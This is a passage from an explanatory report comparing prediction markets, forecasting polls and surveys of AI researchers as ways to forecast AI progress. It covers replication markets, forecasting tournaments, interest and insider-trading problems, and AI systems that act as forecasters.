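Both methods were too optimistic. In the pooled data, the average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and the average survey answer was 61%, but only 49% did. Trading for money didn't remove an error that most participants shared. AI researchers also shared an error when they recently underestimated progress in mathematics and coding, so a market of the same researchers might well have repeated it.

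The markets were more reliable when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings predicted to fail replicated, while 25 of the 72 predicted to replicate failed. Some of those 25 may be real effects that the replications were too small to detect.

A simple rule, predicting that a finding will replicate only if its p-value is 0.005 or less, did as well as the markets. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or less, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These percentages imply that the rule would have been right about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets. Gordon and his co-authors took the threshold from a 2018 proposal for redefining statistical significance, so they probably didn't choose it to fit these data.

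In a later project on COVID-19 research, the organisers set the market's opening prices from p-values. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, these prices classified 76% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 69% for the final prices and 72% for the average answer in a survey that paid for good forecasts. The differences are small, but there is no sign that trading improved on the opening prices.

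The stated probabilities in these surveys are probably close to the best that surveys can produce. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that participants in such projects have always answered the survey before trading, which may have improved their answers. Expecting to bet on a question soon gives people a reason to read the material carefully that ESPAI respondents don't have. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest randomising the order, which would help to test this. They also doubt whether the market's small gain in accuracy is worth its extra cost.

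Predicting replications is also easier than predicting new results, because forecasters can inspect the original result. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that 39 researchers could predict 22 new results in a US defence research programme, whether through a market or a survey. Forecasts about AI are probably somewhere in between in difficulty, because forecasters have no earlier experiment to inspect but often have a trend in test scores.

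### A tournament with random assignment

The Good Judgment Project, the team that Mellers and Tetlock led in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, ran a larger comparison. Over two seasons, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned them to a prediction market or to prediction polls, in which they stated probabilities and updated them as often as they liked. Some people in the polls worked alone and others in teams. The organisers ranked traders in the market by their earnings in play money and people in the polls by their Brier scores.

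*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports that market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But when the researchers used a better method to combine the teams' forecasts, the polls beat the market. Their advantage was largest early in long-running questions. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the analysis excluded superforecasters, so they weren't the reason for the polls' advantage.

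The better method adjusts for three problems with a simple average. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) details the method as the project used it in its final season.

Some people forecast once and never return to update their answer, so the method used only the most recent 20% of the forecasts from ordinary teams. A market favors recent forecasts automatically, because its price is that of the latest trade.

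A simple average also gives a poor forecaster as much weight as a good one. The method gave more weight to people with better Brier scores on earlier questions, so the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the middle one. If the best forecaster says 80% and the middle one says 40%, their simple average is 60%, but their weighted average is about 78%. The weights also depended on how often people updated their forecasts, how much time they spent on the site, and their scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but these mattered less.

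The third problem is that averages tend to be too cautious. Suppose several people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70%. Someone who had all the evidence would say more than 70%, but the average stays at 70%. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%:

Adjusted probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where p is the average and a is a number greater than 1. With a = 1.5, the value used for ordinary teams, 70% becomes 78% and 30% becomes 22%, while 50% stays the same. If everybody relied on the same evidence, though, 70% was already the right answer and the adjustment makes it overconfident. The project could choose a sensible value for a because it had hundreds of resolved questions from earlier seasons.

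### Asking traders what they believe

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, but the people in the polls still saw different information from the traders. In the tournament's third season, the Good Judgment Project removed that difference by asking 535 people in one of its markets to state the probability of the event each time they placed an order. The stated probabilities and the orders therefore came from the same people, looking at the same prices at the same moment.

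The project compared the prices with the stated probabilities on 113 questions. Its Brier scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they are twice what the method used so far would give, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremized | 0.210 |
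| Market price | 0.227 |

In the first row, the market was much more accurate than the stated probabilities. Dropping old answers closed more than half of that gap, and weighting by past accuracy put the stated probabilities slightly ahead. Extremizing, the most technical of the three steps, added the least. The final lead over the market could be due to chance (p = 0.15) and is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%.

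The average of the price and the processed probabilities was the most accurate, and significantly more accurate than the price alone (p = 0.004), so the traders knew something the price didn't reflect. The stated probabilities were more accurate than the prices when the outcome was months away, but less accurate just before it. The project's analysis didn't support one possible explanation, that traders don't want to tie up their funds for months.

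These traders were not paid for the accuracy of their stated probabilities; those who forecast enough events got a $250 gift card regardless. They still seem to have answered seriously, because only 16% of their orders had an expected loss based on the probabilities they stated.

People had seen the market price before they answered, so the result doesn't show that a poll can replace a market. The randomised comparison of markets with separate polls is better evidence for that.

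### Who forecasts and how they trade

Atanasov and colleagues found that markets and team polls performed more similarly in the fourth season, which had 136 questions. By then the project had identified enough superforecasters to run both a market and a poll just for them. Scores again range from 0 to 2.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants (404 and 430 people) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
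| Superforecasters (122 and 139 people) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

The polls scored slightly better in both rows, but the difference between polls and markets wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The difference between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters was about three times as large and clearly significant. A simple average of the superforecasters' probabilities had an error 15% lower than the ordinary teams' fully processed forecasts. The second row is weaker evidence about which method is better, because superforecasters weren't randomly assigned to the market or the poll, and many chose which to join.

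Polls may have lost their clear lead partly because the market's design changed. The market in the 2017 comparison needed a buyer and a seller to agree on each trade, but the fourth season used Hanson's market maker. In the third season, the project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one of the two designs and found that the market maker's prices were more accurate, especially on questions with little trading.

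Both methods also helped find good forecasters. People who reached the top 2% in a market later did about as well in a poll as those who had reached the top 2% in a poll. Lower down the rankings, Brier scores predicted the next season's rank better than market earnings did, perhaps because one lucky bet can make up much of a trader's profit.

### Real money and play money

The tournament's markets used play money, so they can't show what real stakes would add. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two betting websites on 208 professional American football games in 2003. Traders on TradeSports risked their own money, trading an average of $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures gave its traders play money, and those with the most could use it to bid for a few prizes worth several hundred dollars.

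The two sites were equally accurate, each with a Brier score of about 0.219 (lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25). The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a contest with 1,947 people who stated probabilities for the same games. After 14 weeks, the play-money market ranked 11th and the real-money market 12th. The simple average of the contestants' probabilities ranked 39th, with a score of about 0.227.

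Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of using real money may have cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to anyone who is already rich. On NewsFutures, people could build up play money only by forecasting well, so the best forecasters could place the largest bets. A play-money market therefore weights people by their past accuracy, much as the tournament's algorithm did.

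People weren't randomly assigned to the two sites, and those willing to gamble may differ from those who play for fun. Fans and journalists also study football intensely without being paid to, so playing for real money could do little to improve the forecasts. The result may not apply to questions that few people would research for pleasure, such as when robots will wire houses. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) studied thousands of sports and film events and found that betting markets were only very slightly more accurate than polls on football games. But most fans have already seen the betting odds, which makes polls and markets look alike.

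### What a market bundles together

No study separately measures the effect of each feature that a market adds to a questionnaire. The table shows what each comparison kept the same and what it changed.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replication surveys and markets | People, questions and background material | Payment, sight of other people's views, choice of bets, time to revise, method of combining |
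| Randomised polls and markets | Type of people, questions, flat payment, chance to update | Stating or trading, kind of feedback, teamwork, method of combining |
| Traders' probabilities and prices | People, questions, timing, information | Stating or trading, method of combining |
| Real-money and play-money markets | Questions and basic trading rules | Money at risk, type of people |

Payment appears to explain little of the market's advantage in these studies. Polls matched or beat markets in the tournament when neither paid for accuracy, and real money made no visible difference in the football forecasts. But all the participants had volunteered to forecast, many of them for months. Researchers invited to spend 16 minutes on a survey may need more encouragement, and these comparisons provide little evidence about that.

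The method of combining answers explains more. In the third season, the same traders' probabilities went from clearly worse than the market price to at least as good when only the method of combining them changed. That test also isolates the benefit of discarding old answers. It can't show how much people gain from being able to update their answers, because everyone could.

In the replication markets, about 65% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first hour of trading and 90% within a week. Little relevant news arrives while such a market is open, so most of the improvement came from traders responding to each other and to prices they thought were wrong. Continuous updating should matter more for AI forecasts, because a new model can make them out of date overnight.

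Who chooses to trade seems to matter less than Hanson's theory suggests. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated their survey analysis with the people who answered the survey but never traded, and the results were very similar. This comparison doesn't test whether traders know which questions to bet on. In the tournament's third season, the ten most active of the 535 traders placed about a third of all orders, so a few people had a large influence on the prices. That helps accuracy if they are the best informed, but the prices wouldn't represent the opinion of a whole field.

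None of these studies isolates the effect of feedback. Traders and poll participants in the tournament all learned how they were doing, and the replication markets paid out only after trading had ended. Feedback may have taught people to forecast better, but the studies show only that the scores helped the organisers, who needed them to decide whose forecasts to trust.

### What a survey of AI researchers could borrow

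A poll that scores people on near-term AI questions, lets them update and combines their answers well could probably capture much of a market's advantage. Unlike a market price, it would preserve each person's answer. ESPAI can't track people's accuracy in its present form, because each respondent estimates dates for only four of the narrower tasks, which is too few to establish a record, and most people answer only one round. The 2019 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues also showed how hard it is to reach the same people again. LEAP is better placed to track accuracy, because it returns to the same panel and already has some resolved questions.

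The easiest way to improve the surveys is to make them faster. AI Impacts published its December 2024 answers 21 months after collecting them. By then, every answer was old by the standards of the tournament, where discarding old forecasts made one of the largest differences. Asking a small random group of researchers every few months would keep the forecast current at a modest cost.

Extremizing is less suitable. It would leave the 2047 date for HLMI unchanged, since a 50% chance stays at 50%, but with a = 1.5 it would lower the chance of HLMI by 2027 from 10% to under 4%. No forecasts of this kind have resolved, so there is no data for choosing a. Extremizing also does harm when forecasters share much of their evidence, as AI researchers do.

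Weighting forecasters by past accuracy would help most with forecasts for the next year or two. It might barely change the average date for HLMI, because people's near-term accuracy was only weakly related to their HLMI dates in the AI Digest survey.

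## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms on AI questions

People can already bet on AI progress without AI Impacts giving them a stake. Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts for real money. Manifold's traders mostly use a play currency called mana, which they can give to charity but can't withdraw. Metaculus is a prediction poll, where forecasters earn a reputation instead of money, and it combines their probabilities, giving some forecasters more weight.

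Very little real-money betting on these platforms is about AI. The head of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, analysed Kalshi and Polymarket for Asterisk (2026). Sport made up about 90% of trading on Kalshi, while sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices made up over 80% on Polymarket. The two sites had a few dozen AI markets with $25 million of trading in total, compared with $3.8 billion on risks such as wars and bank failures.

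Gambling law, which Hanson saw as the main obstacle in 2003, is still a problem. In October 2026 Utah brought criminal charges against Kalshi and two of its founders for promoting gambling, and the Trump administration took the company's side (Novak, 2026, *Trump's CTFC Steps in to Defend Kalshi as Utah Brings Criminal Charges*).

### What people bet on

Many of the AI contracts are about which company will lead a ranking on a certain day. On October 13, 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23%, and OpenAI less than 1%, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after releasing new models.

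A longer contract on Kalshi is about whose model will have the highest coding average on LiveBench, a public set of AI tests, on December 31, 2026. Another Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), put the price of the Anthropic contract at nearly 60 cents in August. Anthropic's model then led with 85.99 points, about two more than OpenAI's best. A panel of eight, whom 商傳媒 describes as experts from different fields, gave Anthropic a median probability of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%. If the panel was right, anyone who paid 60 cents would lose 25 cents on average. The result of one contract can't show whether markets or panels forecast better.

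The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that the winner would be a company without a contract on Kalshi, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place in August. Traders who agreed with that estimate would expect the nine prices to add up to about 90 cents instead of a dollar.

### Dates for general AI

Dates on forecasting platforms have been earlier than those from ESPAI. In January 2024, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* put the platforms' dates for human-level AI between 2031 and 2038. About three months earlier, ESPAI respondents had given 2047 for HLMI. Metaculus's median date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, while the ESPAI date for HLMI was 2042 in the December 2024 round.

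Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Metaculus asks when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. HLMI is a harder target, so a general system could arrive years before it.

Forecasts also depend heavily on who answers. The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025 used the same definition of HLMI as ESPAI and ran at about the same time as ESPAI's latest round. According to Epoch AI, 90% of its respondents expected HLMI by 2040, which is before the date by which ESPAI gives HLMI a 50% chance. Neither survey was a market, so betting can't explain the difference. The earlier dates on Metaculus may likewise reflect who forecasts there more than any incentive to be accurate.

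### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a paid contest on AI progress. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best AI score on each of four tests as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool, with larger shares for the later dates. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, written by a contestant, reports 146 forecasters. If all of them forecast every test, the average prize was $34 per person per test for all four years combined.

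*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The exact MMLU score in the table comes from Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

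The contestants had considered scores as high as the actual ones on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. The record on MATH was about 7% until the day of the deadline, when Google reported that its Minerva system had scored 50.3%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the MATH forecast would have been too high.

Steinhardt considered whether the contestants just hadn't tried very hard. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter, which probably made some forecasts look overconfident. But he had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. Their forecast was also much too low, even though they worked at a high hourly rate and could enter any range they liked. They gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score above 50.3% by 2026, and it reached that score four years early.

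He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But he had no written forecasts from researchers to check this against.

Hypermind contestants could win money for their June 2023 forecasts, while Metaculus forecasters were unpaid. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the Metaculus forecasters did better overall, even though Hypermind accepted forecasts for four weeks longer. The Hypermind forecasts were better on MATH, but the contestants again badly underestimated MMLU. The Metaculus forecast for MATH was too high, with a median of 76.3% (*What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*) compared with a result of 69.6%.

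AI experts in the 2022 tournament also did better than Steinhardt had expected. He thought this was partly because people who choose to enter a tournament know more, and partly because they made formal forecasts with small rewards. But he was comparing their forecasts with casual remarks from the year before, so he couldn't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of having to write down a number.

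### Did money prevent underestimates?

Forecasters with money at stake clearly underestimated AI progress in Steinhardt's contest, at least in mathematics and language. More recent forecasts have overestimated progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

In early 2025 Manifold had a small market with cash prizes called *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* Traders gave a 59% chance to a score of at least 50% and a 12% chance to the range from 40% to 45%. The best score was 40.7%. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey had predicted 40%, so in this case an ordinary survey was more accurate than the market.

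Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, did well at predicting the result of the 2025 ARC Prize, a competition for AI systems that solve visual puzzles. In their final forecast on *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize winner*, they gave a 54% probability to the correct range, a winning score between 20% and 30%.

*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on Manifold with 5 million mana of trading, stood at 45% at one point before AI won gold in July 2025. That was much higher than the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, but the traders had about two more years of news, including a silver-medal result from Google DeepMind, so the difference doesn't show that trading made them better forecasters.

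Nobody seems to have scored the AI markets as a group. The closest evidence is the Asterisk analysis, which included 5,703 settled markets on subjects the author considered useful. More trading was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days. Shorter markets, which include those on the weekly and monthly AI rankings, showed no clear relationship. The author suggests that popular topics may attract less informed traders, or that a few people may account for most of the money.

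### Waiting for the payout

A price equals a probability only if traders don't mind waiting for their money. If they could earn interest at a rate r elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 after T years if an event happens is worth

p / (1 + r)ᵀ

today, where p is the chance of the event. At 5% interest, an even chance of $1 in 20 years is worth about 19 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would think the traders were sceptical.

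There may be no price at all, because the exchange must collect the full $1 payout from the buyers of "yes" and "no" before it can promise to pay it. If both think the chance is 50%, each will pay only 19 cents for a 20-year contract, which leaves them 62 cents short. They will pay more if they disagree, because each then thinks their own side is more likely to win. The table shows how far apart their probabilities must be for both to expect a gain.

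| Years until payout | Value of an even chance of $1 | Disagreement needed to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 cents | 5 points |
| 5 | 39 cents | 28 points |
| 10 | 31 cents | 63 points |
| 20 | 19 cents | Impossible |

If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, even someone certain of "yes" and someone certain of "no" wouldn't trade on a question that takes more than about 14 years to resolve, because a $1 payout that far away is worth less than 50 cents today. A trader can plan to sell early, but the next buyer has to wait out the remaining years or find another buyer. An exchange can solve the problem by paying interest on the stakes. If stakes in a 20-year market earned 5% a year, the winner would get $1 plus 20 years' interest, and 50 cents would again be a fair price for an even chance.

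Interest doesn't help with markets on catastrophes, because nobody could collect afterward. AI Impacts points out that this also affects markets on when human-level AI will arrive, because many people think it could lead to extinction. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and a one in five chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived. The trader can collect on "yes" in 40% of futures and on "no" in 50%. Money is worthless in the other 10%, so the fair price for a "yes" contract that pays $1 is 40/90 of a dollar, or 44 cents. The price falls further below traders' real probability the more dangerous they think AI is.

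### Thin trading and disputed results

Prices are imprecise in markets where few people trade. In autumn 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 of trading across all its contracts. Traders favoured a value between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, for which "yes" cost 68.3 cents and "no" cost 37.3 cents. A correct share paid $1, so someone who thought the chance was between 62.7% and 68.3% couldn't expect to profit from buying either side and had no reason to correct the price.

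The problem is worse for unlikely outcomes. For a value between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, "yes" cost 11.1 cents and "no" 96.8 cents, so anyone who put the chance between 3.2% and 11.1% had no reason to trade. A reader would therefore learn little from these prices about whether the chance was closer to 3% or 11%.

Traders also disagree about which results should count. In another Manifold market on the same FrontierMath scores, some objected to using AI companies' own figures because the companies have an incentive to exaggerate, while others wanted to count OpenAI's reported score of 32%. Soon after the 2023 MATH deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%. In the comments on Steinhardt's post, one reader said that nothing in the wording of the Metaculus question excluded this result. A member of the team behind the test replied that they had designed the questions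 for systems without a calculator. The 84.3% score differed from the official result by almost 15 points, more than twice the error in the Metaculus forecast.

Detailed rules prevent some of these disputes. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, a second Manifold market on the olympiad, required the AI to work under the same time limits as human competitors and reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. But rules can't cover every event. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could be used for persuasion, and OpenAI then removed the category. Epoch AI lists the question as having no answer.

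### Trading by insiders

Employees of AI companies know some answers in advance. One participant in Steinhardt's contest learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and chose not to forecast that test. In the comments on Steinhardt's 2023 post, another reader thought that such people should bet, because markets are meant to be accurate. A third replied that betting would betray whoever had trusted them with the secret.

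OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report cited in Gizmodo's *The great insider trading reckoning reportedly hits OpenAI*. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 bets from 60 accounts as suspicious, including some on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. The suspicious activity goes back to March 2023, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Unusual Whales looked at signs such as account age and bet size, so some of these traders may just have been lucky.

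Insiders also risk prosecution. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google engineer who allegedly made over $1.2 million on Polymarket. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026) says he was accused of looking up unpublished figures on the year's most searched people, so the case wasn't about AI. Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) adds that Polymarket had recently rewritten its rules to clearly forbid trading by anyone who may have confidential information or could influence the outcome.

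In October 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss charges against a soldier who allegedly used military secrets to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. The judge ruled that US commodities law covers trading on misappropriated information but left open whether the law applies to these contracts, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026).

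Insider trading makes the price more accurate, but it can also drive other traders away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, the event has a 30% chance, and one order in five comes from an insider who knows the outcome. The other traders are equally likely to buy or sell. Insiders buy if the event is going to happen and sell if it isn't, so the event happens 39% of the time after a buy order and 22% of the time after a sell order. To avoid losing money, a dealer must charge buyers 39 cents and pay sellers only 22. Traders without inside information pay for this gap, and some of them will stop trading.

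Insiders' private information is mostly about the next few months. An employee may know the date of a product launch, but no one at OpenAI has inside information about when machines will do every job. Banning insiders from trading would therefore make prices less accurate on release dates but do little harm to long-range forecasts.

### Are these forecasts useful?

Markets can react to news on the day it breaks, which ESPAI can't. They also make people commit to precise claims. The Asterisk author, who has worked on forecasting since 2020 and is optimistic about markets in principle, gives an example from June 2025. Many Middle East experts dismissed the idea that the United States would strike Iran's nuclear programme, while markets put the chance that week at 58% and American bombers were already on their way. The author thinks good markets on AI could find readers, because many people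 and organisations want better information about new technology.

But the same author finds the current AI markets too poor for anyone to base a decision on. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI cover too short a period to help a company choose a supplier. They also rely on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, which the author says AI experts don't consider credible.

Better incentives wouldn't fix badly chosen questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that AI forecasting has seldom been tied to specific decisions. One Metaculus question, for example, was how many papers on language processing would appear online over nine years, and even an exact answer would be hard to act on. Metaculus has produced well-calibrated forecasts for more than ten years, but according to the Asterisk author, Metaculus's former chief technology officer,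 institutions have made little use of them.

The critics are right about most of the questions on offer, but the problem isn't inherent to markets. A sponsor could fund an automated market maker for questions about ESPAI's near-term milestones, such as whether AI can build a payment-processing site by 2028. A commercial exchange has little reason to fund one while its customers prefer to bet on football.

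### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with people on these platforms. Most are ordinary language models inside a program that has them search for evidence, split up the work and produce a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a July 2026 test in which a FutureSearch system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, compared with 8.8% from a rival system made by the company Preseen and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster.

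That was one question, and its answer isn't known yet. Larger comparisons use events that resolve soon. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced a test that adds new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets, and regularly collects forecasts from people and language models. Because the events haven't happened when the forecasts are made, a model can't have seen the answers in its training data.

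Metaculus runs separate tournaments for AI systems and professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson and Bash, who work there, say that Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 outside developers took part, and Metaculus entered 42 systems of its own. Its 2026 review, *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, concludes that AI systems forecast better than the public and about as well as active forecasters, but worse than the best professionals.

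Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale in July 2026, compared with 36 for professional forecasters. Scores were rising by 0.9 points a month, so at that rate the systems would catch up in about six months. The estimate combined a trend line with an older figure for how much the extra software helps, so it could easily be off by several months. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the top two places and a Preseen system came third. Partway through the summer contest, the Preseen system was 40th, which shows how much luck affects a single tournament.

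Some developers also report large profits. One told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A system can make such profits without better judgment than the best human forecasters, because it can check hundreds of markets a week for small mistakes that a person wouldn't have time to find. He didn't expect to repeat the result, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals were starting to compete for the rest.

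Automated trading should make neglected markets more accurate, but prices will increasingly reflect the output of a few companies' models instead of the views of many people. If those models share a weakness, the many trading systems built on them could all make the same mistake.

AI forecasters could make it cheap to keep forecasts up to date. At $8 each, a thousand forecasts would cost $8,000, less than a tenth of what AI Impacts spent on payments for its 2023 survey. However, AI forecasters have been scored mostly on elections, wars and other events within a few months, not on the long-term course of AI. The Astral Codex Ten author asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, was not persuaded, partly because AI experts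 have sometimes forecast AI better than superforecasters have.
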